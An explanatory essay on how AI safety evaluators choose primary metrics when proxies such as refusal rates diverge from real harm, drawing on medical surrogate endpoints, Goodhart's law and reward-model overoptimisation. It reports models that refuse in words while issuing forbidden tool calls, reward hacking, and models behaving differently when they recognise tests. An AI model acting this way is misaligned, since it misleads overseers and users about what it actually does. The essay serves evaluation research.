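# Choosing primary metrics for AI safety evaluations when proxy measures diverge from harm

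## Harm, proxies and primary metrics

Developers, government bodies and independent researchers run AI safety evaluations to judge how likely an AI system is to injure people, cost them money or help someone commit a dangerous act. Evaluators seldom observe these harms directly. Instead, they measure something easier to observe, such as how often the system refuses harmful requests, and infer from that how safe the system is. Sometimes the measure improves while the danger stays the same or grows, and evaluators then have to decide which measure to base their conclusion on.

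Suppose a company connects its office assistant, a language model, to the payment system through a "tool", a function that the model calls by writing its name and inputs. Company rules require a second signature on any transfer above £10,000. An employee writes that a supplier is getting impatient and asks the assistant to send £40,000 now, without the signature. In tests before the company connected the tool, the assistant firmly declined requests like this one. With the tool connected, it writes the same refusal but issues the transfer in the same turn.

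Researchers have seen models do this with other tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, recorded Google's Gemma 3 27B telling a user that it could not pull a patient's full record without a proper access request. The same response contained a call to the records tool for protected health information, using a patient number the user had never supplied.

The *harm outcome* is the injury, loss or dangerous act that an evaluation is ultimately about. In the bank case, it is the company's lost £40,000. The refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines in words, is a *proxy*, a quantity that evaluators measure in place of the harm outcome because it is cheaper, faster or safer to observe. The number of improper transfer calls is also a proxy, since a call is not yet a loss, but it is the *closer measure* because fewer untested steps separate it from the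 loss. Suppose the developer retrains the model, and on the same 100 improper requests, refusals rise from 70 to 90 while transfer calls rise from 20 to 25. If those figures hold up, they show *divergence*, which occurs when a proxy improves while an independently measured closer measure does not.

The company still has to decide which figure determines whether the assistant goes live. The *primary metric* is the result that evaluators name in advance as the basis for their conclusion. They may also name a *secondary metric* in advance, which helps interpret the primary metric but doesn't decide the conclusion. If transfer calls are the primary metric, the refusal rate could still be a useful secondary metric, because staff who read only the assistant's replies would believe its refusals. Evaluators have to name the metrics in advance because the retrained model looks better on one figure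 and worse on the other, and anyone who wants to launch would be inclined to choose the favourable one. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a benchmark for agents with tools, treats the absence of forbidden tool calls as the primary safety metric. It separately reports how often a model refuses but makes the forbidden call anyway, as a measure of how far anyone can rely on the model's refusals.

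### From harm down to a reported rate

Several steps separate the loss from the percentage in an evaluation report, and each depends on an assumption. An evaluator who reads the table from the bottom up, inferring the loss from the percentage, relies on all of these assumptions.

| Level | In the bank case | What has to be true for it to stand in for the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the world | The company loses £40,000 | |
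| Harmful act | The payment system sends the money | Nobody stops or reverses the payment |
| Harmful output | The model writes the transfer call | The payment system executes the call |
| Judge's label | A rule flags the call because the signature field is empty | The rule catches improper calls and leaves proper ones alone |
| Reported rate | 25 flagged calls in 100 test requests | The test requests resemble those that staff will make, in kind and in proportion |

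Researchers rarely test how their measures relate to harm. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from system safety engineering between harm, which people experience, and a hazard, which is a condition where some property of a system has left its expected range and harm becomes possible. They collected 791 measures of AI ethics principles from 257 papers and sorted them by the part of the system each one assesses. About 57% assess the model, 43% its output and 25% the interaction between users and outputs (one measure can fall under several headings). They found little documentation of how the measures relate to harm that users experience.

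A metric with an alarming name may still be a distant proxy for harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure in which benchmark designers turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a score. In the paper's example, a toxicity score drops from 0.48 to 0.23. This does not necessarily mean that users encounter half as much harm, because the scale usually comes with no evidence about what a given drop means for them.

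Lower down, the trouble is the *judge*, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the judge's verdict from the verdict that a correct application of the definition of harm would give. They study attack success rates, the share of adversarial attempts scored as producing the prohibited behaviour. If the true rate is α, the rate that a judge will report on average is

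(share of harmful outputs it catches × α) + (share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags × (1 − α)).

In their worked example, two systems both have a true harm rate of 0.5, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's outputs. Yet the reported rates average 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A reader who saw only the reported rates would conclude that the first system is safer, but the difference comes only from the judge's mistakes. Fixed rules also make mistakes, and those that Gupta and colleagues wrote to detect unsafe tool calls fire on 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, depending on the model.

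Evaluators have to define harm before they can choose a metric for it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish the broad idea people have in mind, the explicit definition they settle on, the instrument they build from that definition, and the resulting numbers. A disagreement about the definition is different from a disagreement about the instrument. For example, if a manager signs an hour after the assistant has sent the money, the finance director and the auditor may disagree about whether the transfer was improper, even though the judge has made no error. A definition can also be precise without capturing harm. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition without error, but the resulting rate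 would carry no information about safety.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, use the term "warrant" for whatever connects a tally of passes and fails to a claim about the model. They audited HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour, to see whether a single underlying tendency to refuse could explain the results of 81 models. A statistical model with several tendencies predicted held-out results much better than a model with one. A higher score means that a model passed more often, but on this evidence it does not show that the model has more of a single disposition to refuse.

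"Closer" is relative, so a metric can be closer to harm than one measure and further from it than another. A transfer call in a test is closer to the loss of money than a refusal is, but further from it than a payment that goes through in a replica of the bank's system. Even that simulated payment is a proxy, since no real bank had the chance to block it and nobody lost anything. The published tests use measures that are fairly far from harm. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls that models wrote without executing them, and Cartagena and Teixeira score what a model attempts, whether or not a downstream system would have permitted it. Evaluators can also bring a metric closer to harm without changing it. For example, if the company shows that its payment system executes every well-formed call, the step from output to act has been tested.

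### Noise, bias and divergence

People who call a metric "unreliable" may mean any of several faults, which have different remedies. In the invented data below, the true figures count improper transfers per 100 requests. The readings under noise and bias are attempts to count the same thing, while the readings under divergence count requests the assistant failed to refuse. A lower number therefore looks better throughout.

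| Fault | What the evaluator tests | True figures | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | One unchanged version, three times | 20, 20, 20 | 17, 24, 19 |
| Bias | Three successive versions | 30, 20, 10 | 24, 14, 4 |
| Divergence | Three successive versions | 10, 15, 20 | 30, 20, 10 |

A noisy metric gives readings that scatter around the true value. The three readings here average 20, and more runs would make that estimate more precise. The biased metric is six too low every time, which is fine if the company only wants to know whether its assistant is improving. But if the company has set a limit of 5, the last version passes with a reading of 4 when the true figure is 10. The diverging metric moves in the wrong direction, falling by two thirds while improper transfers double. More runs would make its readings more precise, but they still wouldn't track improper transfers.

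Measurement researchers have long separated reliability, the consistency of the scoring, from construct validity, whether an instrument captures what it claims to measure, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the same distinction. Published error bars mostly address reliability. Yu and colleagues note that when benchmarks report an average toxicity score with its standard deviation, the spread reflects only how unstable the measurement is, with no check against real-world harm.

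In practice, one fault can turn into another. Bias leaves a comparison intact only while it stays constant, which it does not in the two-system example from Chouldechova and colleagues. If retraining taught the assistant to fill the signature field with plausible nonsense, the rule that looks for empty fields would miss more improper calls with each version. At some point the growing bias would become divergence, with the rule's readings falling while the true figure rose.

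Noise can also look like divergence. In the opening case, transfer calls rose from 20 to 25, with 100 requests per version. If the runs are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The company would need to test more requests before it could say that retraining had failed to reduce improper transfers, let alone that it had increased them.

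An invented table can include the true figures, but a real evaluator has only measurements. A refusal rate that climbs from 70% to 90% doesn't show whether transfer calls have dropped to 5 or risen to 25, so an evaluator can detect divergence only by taking both measures before and after the change. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, makes the same point that a high proxy score is not enough to identify a divergence. Its definition is looser than the one used here, since it also covers cases in which an evaluator has measured the target independently but the target "remains uncertain". That seems too broad, because a rising refusal rate would count as diverging even if the tests had produced too few transfer calls to show whether the calls were increasing or decreasing.

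The second measure must also be independent. Ulurmak and Kurban require a measure of the target that is more than a transformation of the proxy. If the company multiplied its refusals by the average size of a transfer and called the product "losses prevented", that figure would rise whenever refusals rose, and the two could never diverge. It also helps to take both measures on the same cases. Cartagena and Teixeira observe that two separate rates do not show how often both behaviors occur together. A model that refuses half of all requests and makes forbidden calls on half of all requests may do both on the same requests, or may never do both on the same one.

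### Why evaluators use proxies at all

Harm is often too rare for evaluators to measure directly. Yu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to estimate that roughly 5 in every 10,000 queries are requests about self-harm. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts in a benchmark. If it refused at the same rate in ordinary use, it would answer such a request about once in 90,000 queries, and most of those answers might injure nobody. To measure injuries, an evaluator would need an enormous number of conversations and a way to find out what happened to the people in them.

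Other harms are discovered late. The company might not discover an improper transfer until the annual audit, months after it had to decide about the assistant. Some harms would also be unethical to cause just to measure them. According to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), safety evaluations for biological risk do not involve carrying out biological attacks, so they can measure only intermediate factors, such as whether a model provides relevant information or shortens the planning of a hypothetical attack. Medicine similarly uses surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for how patients feel or whether they survive.

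Other harms depend on who uses a system and how often, which nobody can observe before release. Even afterwards, the evidence may be indirect. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers, then combined the failure rates with estimates of how many teenagers seek such advice and which products they use. They estimated that ChatGPT gives roughly 100,000 inadequate responses a month in conversations about non-suicidal self-injury. They call this an illustration of possible exposure. The calculation includes an assumed frequency of use, and the figure does not measure how many teenagers were harmed.

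People still act on these numbers. Wallach and colleagues list the decisions at stake as whether to use a system for a particular purpose, deploy it in a particular setting or redesign it. Stewart and colleagues write that benchmark scores also shape procurement guidelines and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers also use attack success rates to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a new safeguard has worked.

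These faults affect each decision differently. A developer who releases a model because its failure rate is below a limit needs that rate to be accurate, so even a steady bias can lead to a bad release. A buyer comparing two models can tolerate a steady bias, but not a judge whose bias differs between them. A team checking whether a new safeguard helps needs the measured direction of change to be right. Divergence would lead the team to keep a safeguard that does nothing or makes matters worse.

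## When a proxy can stand in for harm, and how the link breaks

Medical researchers faced this problem before AI developers did. Since the 1980s, statisticians have worked out the conditions for using a surrogate endpoint in place of deaths or heart attacks, and doctors have learned what can happen when a surrogate is unreliable.

### Prentice's criteria

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed what he admitted was a rather restrictive use of the word "surrogate". A measurement counts as a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for a treatment effect on the outcome that matters. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets this out as four conditions, where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint:

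1. Z affects T.
2. Z affects S.
3. T depends on S.
4. Among people with the same S, T does not depend on Z.

The fourth condition means that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. For endpoints that measure when an event occurs, Prentice's condition is λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t)), in the notation of the methods review *Informed decision‐making*. Here λ is the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among people who have not yet had it, and S(t) is the surrogate's history up to time t.

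For the bank's assistant, Z is the retraining, S is whether the assistant refuses a request, and T is whether it writes the improper transfer call. The fourth condition requires that retraining not change the rate of calls among refused requests or among unrefused ones. In the opening example, refusals rose from 70 to 90 per 100 requests while calls rose from 20 to 25. Only 10 requests went unrefused after retraining, so at least 15 of the 25 calls came with a refusal. The fourth condition could still hold only if the assistant wrote a call on 27.5% of the requests it refused and 2.5% of the others. In that case, refused requests were already more likely to produce calls before retraining. Otherwise, retraining changed how much the company could infer about the transfer from a refusal.

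A correlation between a proxy and harm is not enough, because it bears only on the third condition. Even meeting all four conditions does not prove that the treatment works by changing the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is therefore not the same as fixing that value by experiment. A marker can also meet the conditions for one treatment and fail them for another. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the conditions conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

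### The arrhythmia trial

A heart attack often leaves the left ventricle prone to extra, premature beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, so doctors had a plausible reason to suppress them. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that patients with ventricular arrhythmias died of heart disease more often, and that drug treatment reduced the arrhythmias. The drugs were approved on that evidence.

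The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether suppressing the extra beats made sudden death less likely. Its investigators randomly assigned patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, according to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that 1,498 patients were in the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo. All had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Their left ventricles pumped out no more than 55% of their blood with each beat. The investigators stopped this comparison early because mortality was high among patients taking the drugs. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that they increased deaths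 from arrhythmia as well as deaths from all causes.

In what statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate that is positively correlated with that outcome.

In a much smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, the surrogate improved while more patients died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Within six weeks, 9 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 on placebo. Among the patients whose hearts could still be recorded, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. Some of the apparent benefit may have arisen because patients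 who had died could not be recorded. A chatbot's satisfaction score has the same weakness if people harmed by the chatbot stop using it.

The flecainide reappraisal points out that most CAST patients had recently had a heart attack, and that few had had procedures to restore blood flow. Guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease despite having no relevant data on them. Even when a trial measures deaths, its results apply most directly to the patients and drugs it studied.

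Regulators still approve drugs based on surrogates. Many drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves early on this basis never reach full approval after trials with clinical endpoints, according to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026). The same paper warns against using an AI model's predictions as the surrogate merely because the model predicts well. A model that accurately predicts who will fall ill may still mismeasure a treatment's effect.

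### A proxy that halves while harm rises

An AI developer can produce the surrogate paradox without making any reply more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations with people at risk of harming themselves. The developer counts harmful replies and retrains the model to avoid them. The retrained model gives half as many, but it also avoids the whole subject more often and answers many people with a bare refusal instead of support. All figures in this example are invented.

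| Reply | Share of cases in which harm follows | Replies before | Replies after | Expected harms before | Expected harms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30% | 200 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Supportive | 1% | 7,000 | 4,000 | 70 | 40 |
| Bare refusal | 3% | 2,800 | 5,900 | 84 | 177 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 10,000 | 214 | 247 |

Harmful replies are by far the most dangerous kind both before and after retraining, so the proxy correlates with harm in both versions. Turning 100 harmful replies into refusals prevents 27 expected harms, but turning 3,000 supportive replies into refusals adds 60. The retraining would have reduced expected harm only if it had turned fewer than 1,350 supportive replies into refusals.

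The proxy fails the fourth of Prentice's conditions. Among conversations without a harmful reply, harm follows in 1.6% before retraining and 2.2% after, so the proxy misses part of retraining's effect. An evaluator who assumed the 1.6% rate still held would predict a fall from 214 harms to about 186. Counting all three kinds of reply would fix this failure, because the table assumes each kind carries the same risk in both versions. It would not help if the retrained model's supportive replies also became less useful.

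Statisticians have derived conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox, and tests for some of those conditions. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) explains why passing those tests in one study does not rule out the paradox in the next. The relationship between surrogate and outcome would have to be exactly the same in both studies, which is unlikely.

### From single cases to changes in a system

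Before relying on a proxy, a team needs to know whether changes that improve the proxy also tend to reduce harm. Medical statisticians call this relationship *trial-level surrogacy*, as distinct from the link within individual patients that Prentice's conditions describe. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the distinction to products built on language models. It treats each product change as a trial, with one effect on an offline evaluation and another on what users later do.

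Schultzberg proves that neither kind of surrogacy implies the other. Suppose the evaluation score fully accounts for the effect of every change, but higher scores help users after some changes and hurt them after others. Prentice's fourth condition would hold for each change, yet a team that saw only a rising score couldn't tell whether users were better off. Conversely, the effects on the score and on the outcome can always match across changes even though the score does not explain the outcome in individual cases.

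To learn how changes' effects on the evaluation relate to their effects on users, a team needs a record of past changes with both effects measured. Noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's worked examples, effects on the evaluation explain 60% of the variation in effects on users, but the estimate is only 24% without correcting for noise. Pooling different kinds of change can make the relationship look stronger than it is. Schultzberg constructs two groups with no relationship within either, but combining them gives a squared correlation of 0.81 because their averages differ.

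A judge's errors can make an improvement look like a decline. Schultzberg imagines a judge that correctly classifies 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones, but is three percentage points less accurate on good outputs from the new version. A real 2-point rise in the share of good outputs then appears as a 0.25-point fall.

Schultzberg also tried the method on a public archive of headline experiments from the media site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks, although the experiments had measured both fairly precisely. A team willing to accept at most a 10% risk that a change failed to increase clicks would have needed the rating to rise by 134 points. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so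 every change would have needed a live test. However, clarity and clicks are different goals, so the result is weak evidence about evaluations that match their outcomes more closely.

Few developers could assemble such a record for serious harm, which is too rare and too slow to measure after every change, but they could assemble one for some of the steps between the proxy and the harm. For instance, the company could check whether past retraining that reduced transfer calls also reduced completed payments in a replica of the bank's system.

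### Goodhart's law

Using a proxy to make decisions can weaken its link with harm. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy matches its goal imperfectly, so selecting for a high score also selects for some of the mismatch. In the *extremal* variant, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. In the *causal* variant, the two are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. In the *adversarial* variant, someone games the proxy. These mechanisms recur in AI evaluations,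 sometimes several at once.

### Picking the best score

The simplest way to weaken a proxy is to test many candidates and keep the one that scores best on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player.

The size of the disappointment is predictable in simple cases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a score that equals the true value plus independent error. If both follow a normal distribution and the error averages zero, then

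expected true value = average + (score − average) × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of error).

Suppose the company tests 40 versions of its assistant. Their true rates of improper transfers average 20 per 100 requests, with a standard deviation of 3, and the test adds error with a standard deviation of 4. The best version has a measured rate of 10. Its expected true rate is 20 − 10 × 9/25, or 16.4. The company has probably found a better-than-average version, but it should expect an improvement of 3.6 rather than 10. A second test on fresh requests would reveal most of the difference between the measured and true rates.

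Selection does more damage when a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of goal and error under other distributions. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme scores come mainly from extreme errors, and proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, one of the 40 versions might write transfer calls in a format the scoring rule can't parse, and so get a reading near zero whatever it did with the money. The more versions the company tried, the more likely it would be to find one like this. Fresh requests wouldn't help, because the rule would miss those calls too.

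### A shared cause

A proxy and harm can move together because a third factor affects both. Among AI models, the obvious candidate is general capability. Larger models may score better on a quiz about payment rules and also make fewer mistaken transfers, so the quiz appears to predict safety. But training one model on the quiz could raise its score without changing how often it makes mistaken transfers.

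In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far capability accounts for scores on safety benchmarks. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Across 26 chat models, the score captured about 71% of that variation. They then rescaled the safety benchmarks so that higher always meant safer, and calculated each one's rank correlation with the capability score.

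| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives conversational answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids social stereotypes when the question leaves the answer open | −37% |
| HarmBench with TAP attacks | It resists attacks that another model writes | −43% |
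| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

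A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions may mislead fewer people, even if it improved only because it was larger. But we can't tell from the score whether the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable. Greater capability also brings more hazardous knowledge, as the WMDP result shows, so the risk of misuse may rise along with the truthfulness score.

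Whether a proxy works also depends on what is being compared. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, mixes the quality of the confidence estimates with accuracy itself. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that isolates the confidence error. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score can still work for comparing two ways of adjusting confidence within a single model, where accuracy stays much the same.

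These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. They also warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. For instance, HarmBench scores did not rise with capability, but the audit by Stewart and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the scores measure a single tendency to refuse.

### Training on the proxy

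Developers often go further than selecting on a proxy and train a system to improve it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward, which is usually a proxy for what its designers want. A system is usually said to be *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward but does badly by the designers' real standard. Reward hacking is difficult to define because a reward unrelated to the goal would also lead to bad results, but nobody would call that reward a proxy.

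Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, solve this by comparing everything with a *base policy*, a reference way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. Their definition has two parts:

- A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward, across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
- Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

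Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is stricter than divergence because it requires the system to end up worse than the reference. Divergence only requires that the measure closer to harm fail to improve.

A traffic simulation shows how a reasonable proxy can fail. A few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the goal is to shorten everyone's commute. When cars drive in a typical human way, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars optimised for average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the original correlation carried no information about it.

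Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in training a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and each row has its own units.

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy but kept near the base policy (best method) | Trained on the true reward |
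|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not attempted |

The proxy was therefore useful in all four settings as long as the system stayed close to the behaviour for which it was a good guide. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of this. If D measures how far the system's situations and actions have moved from those of the base policy (the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions), then

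gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r,

with each gain in standard deviations under the base policy. Take a proxy with r = 0.8 that has improved by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true reward has improved by at least half a standard deviation. If D is 4, the formula permits a loss of a quarter. The same improvement in the proxy is weaker evidence when the system has changed more. An evaluator can rarely calculate this bound, since r depends on a true reward that nobody has measured.

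Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier traced how the true score changes as training continues. Chatbot developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the chatbot against it. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimised a language model against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

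One method of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original ones. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. They chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

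Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall in the true score, because under the formula for normal errors the expected true score keeps rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For instance, longer answers might be better in the proxy's training examples, and the proxy might keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

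Gao and colleagues used a model as their ground truth, so their experiment left out any gap between human ratings and what people actually want. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also examined the amount of training data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation adds little and risks making the true score worse. If data is the limit, doubling the gain means multiplying log M by four, for example by going from a thousand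 comparisons to a trillion.

A developer's own training score is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if it correlated well with harm before training. Evaluators need a measure that training has not targeted.

### Recognising the test

Selection and training can break the link between a proxy and harm even when a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. A language model can also break it by behaving differently in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that its tests rely on simulated scenarios being realistic enough for a model to act as it would in similar real ones. If a model recognizes that it is probably in a test (*evaluation awareness*) and acts on that, the result may not carry over to real use.

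Suppose the bank's assistant recognises 60% of test requests as tests. It writes improper transfer calls on 5% of the requests it recognises and 25% of those it does not, so its measured rate is 13%. A new version recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise identical, so its measured rate is 7%. If neither version ever mistakes a real request for a test, both write improper calls on 25% of such requests in use, so the danger is unchanged even though the measured rate has almost halved.

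The AI Security Institute measures awareness in two ways. *Prompted* awareness is how well a model can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. *Unprompted* awareness is how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Prompted awareness is an ability the model may not use, while the unprompted measure can miss recognition that the model doesn't state. The institute adds that some awareness may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so a model that knows enough about its situation could reasonably suspect a test.

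Researchers who look for unprompted statements often find few. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate among leading models, but the researchers think models are sometimes aware without revealing it, and they had only limited access to most of the models' reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment in all six open-weight models it examined, but this doesn't show that the models used the distinction when deciding what to do.

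The most direct way to find out whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is to change that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how far models' own values bias their answers. In one experiment, every prompt began with a note that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. For almost all the models, the note increased stated awareness and reduced the measured bias, in many cases greatly. This shows that a test's result can depend on whether the model believes it is being tested. The experiment did not measure how much unstated suspicion had affected the original results, and the note may have worked partly as a hint to be careful.

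Other experiments have had different results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem steered models' awareness of being tested and did change safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. These findings are compatible because a sentence such as "this may be a test" could be a by-product of recognition that has already shaped the answer, in which case deleting the sentence would change little.

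A model can learn to behave differently in tests than with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this. They could then make it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations. It is much less clear how often this difference arises without deliberate training.

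In 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside organisation had declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment. The organisation considered its results unreliable because the model so often said it was being tested. A low rate of misbehaviour could have meant that the model was well behaved or that it had recognised the test.

### What does not carry over from medicine

Checking a proxy against harm once is less reassuring for AI than for a class of drugs, because a successful check gives developers a reason to optimise for the proxy. A developer can train the next version of a language model on last year's benchmark, and the model may respond to signs of a test. A drug such as flecainide acts on the same channels in the heart whichever measurement investigators use, and whether or not anyone is recording.

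This undermines the most demanding assumption in Schultzberg's method, that the next change to a product comes from the same population as the past ones. A new training technique is more like a new class of drug than another dose of an existing drug. Once a team releases changes based on evaluation results alone, it also stops running the live experiments that would show the proxy failing. Schultzberg's remedy is to test a random share of the approved changes in live experiments anyway.

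Prentice's conditions are also harder to check in AI evaluations than in drug trials. In a drug trial, the same patient provides both the surrogate and the outcome. Many AI evaluations score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, while any harm happens later to people who sent different prompts. The evaluator therefore can't observe both the score and the harm in a single case.

AI evaluators have an advantage over clinical researchers because they can give the same request to both the old model and the new one. A patient in a trial usually receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees what the other would have done. For that reason, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Ma et al., 2026) can only put bounds on the proportion of people for whom a good surrogate result hides harm. An evaluator can repeat each request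 to allow for random variation, and record each time whether the model refuses and whether it attempts a transfer. The evaluator can then find the requests on which the new model refuses more often and also attempts more transfers.

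## What a failure rate counts

Giving two versions of the bank's assistant the same requests shows which version makes more improper transfer calls on those requests. It doesn't show how dangerous a rate such as 25% would be in use. Roughly,

expected harm = number of such requests × true failure rate × average harm per failure.

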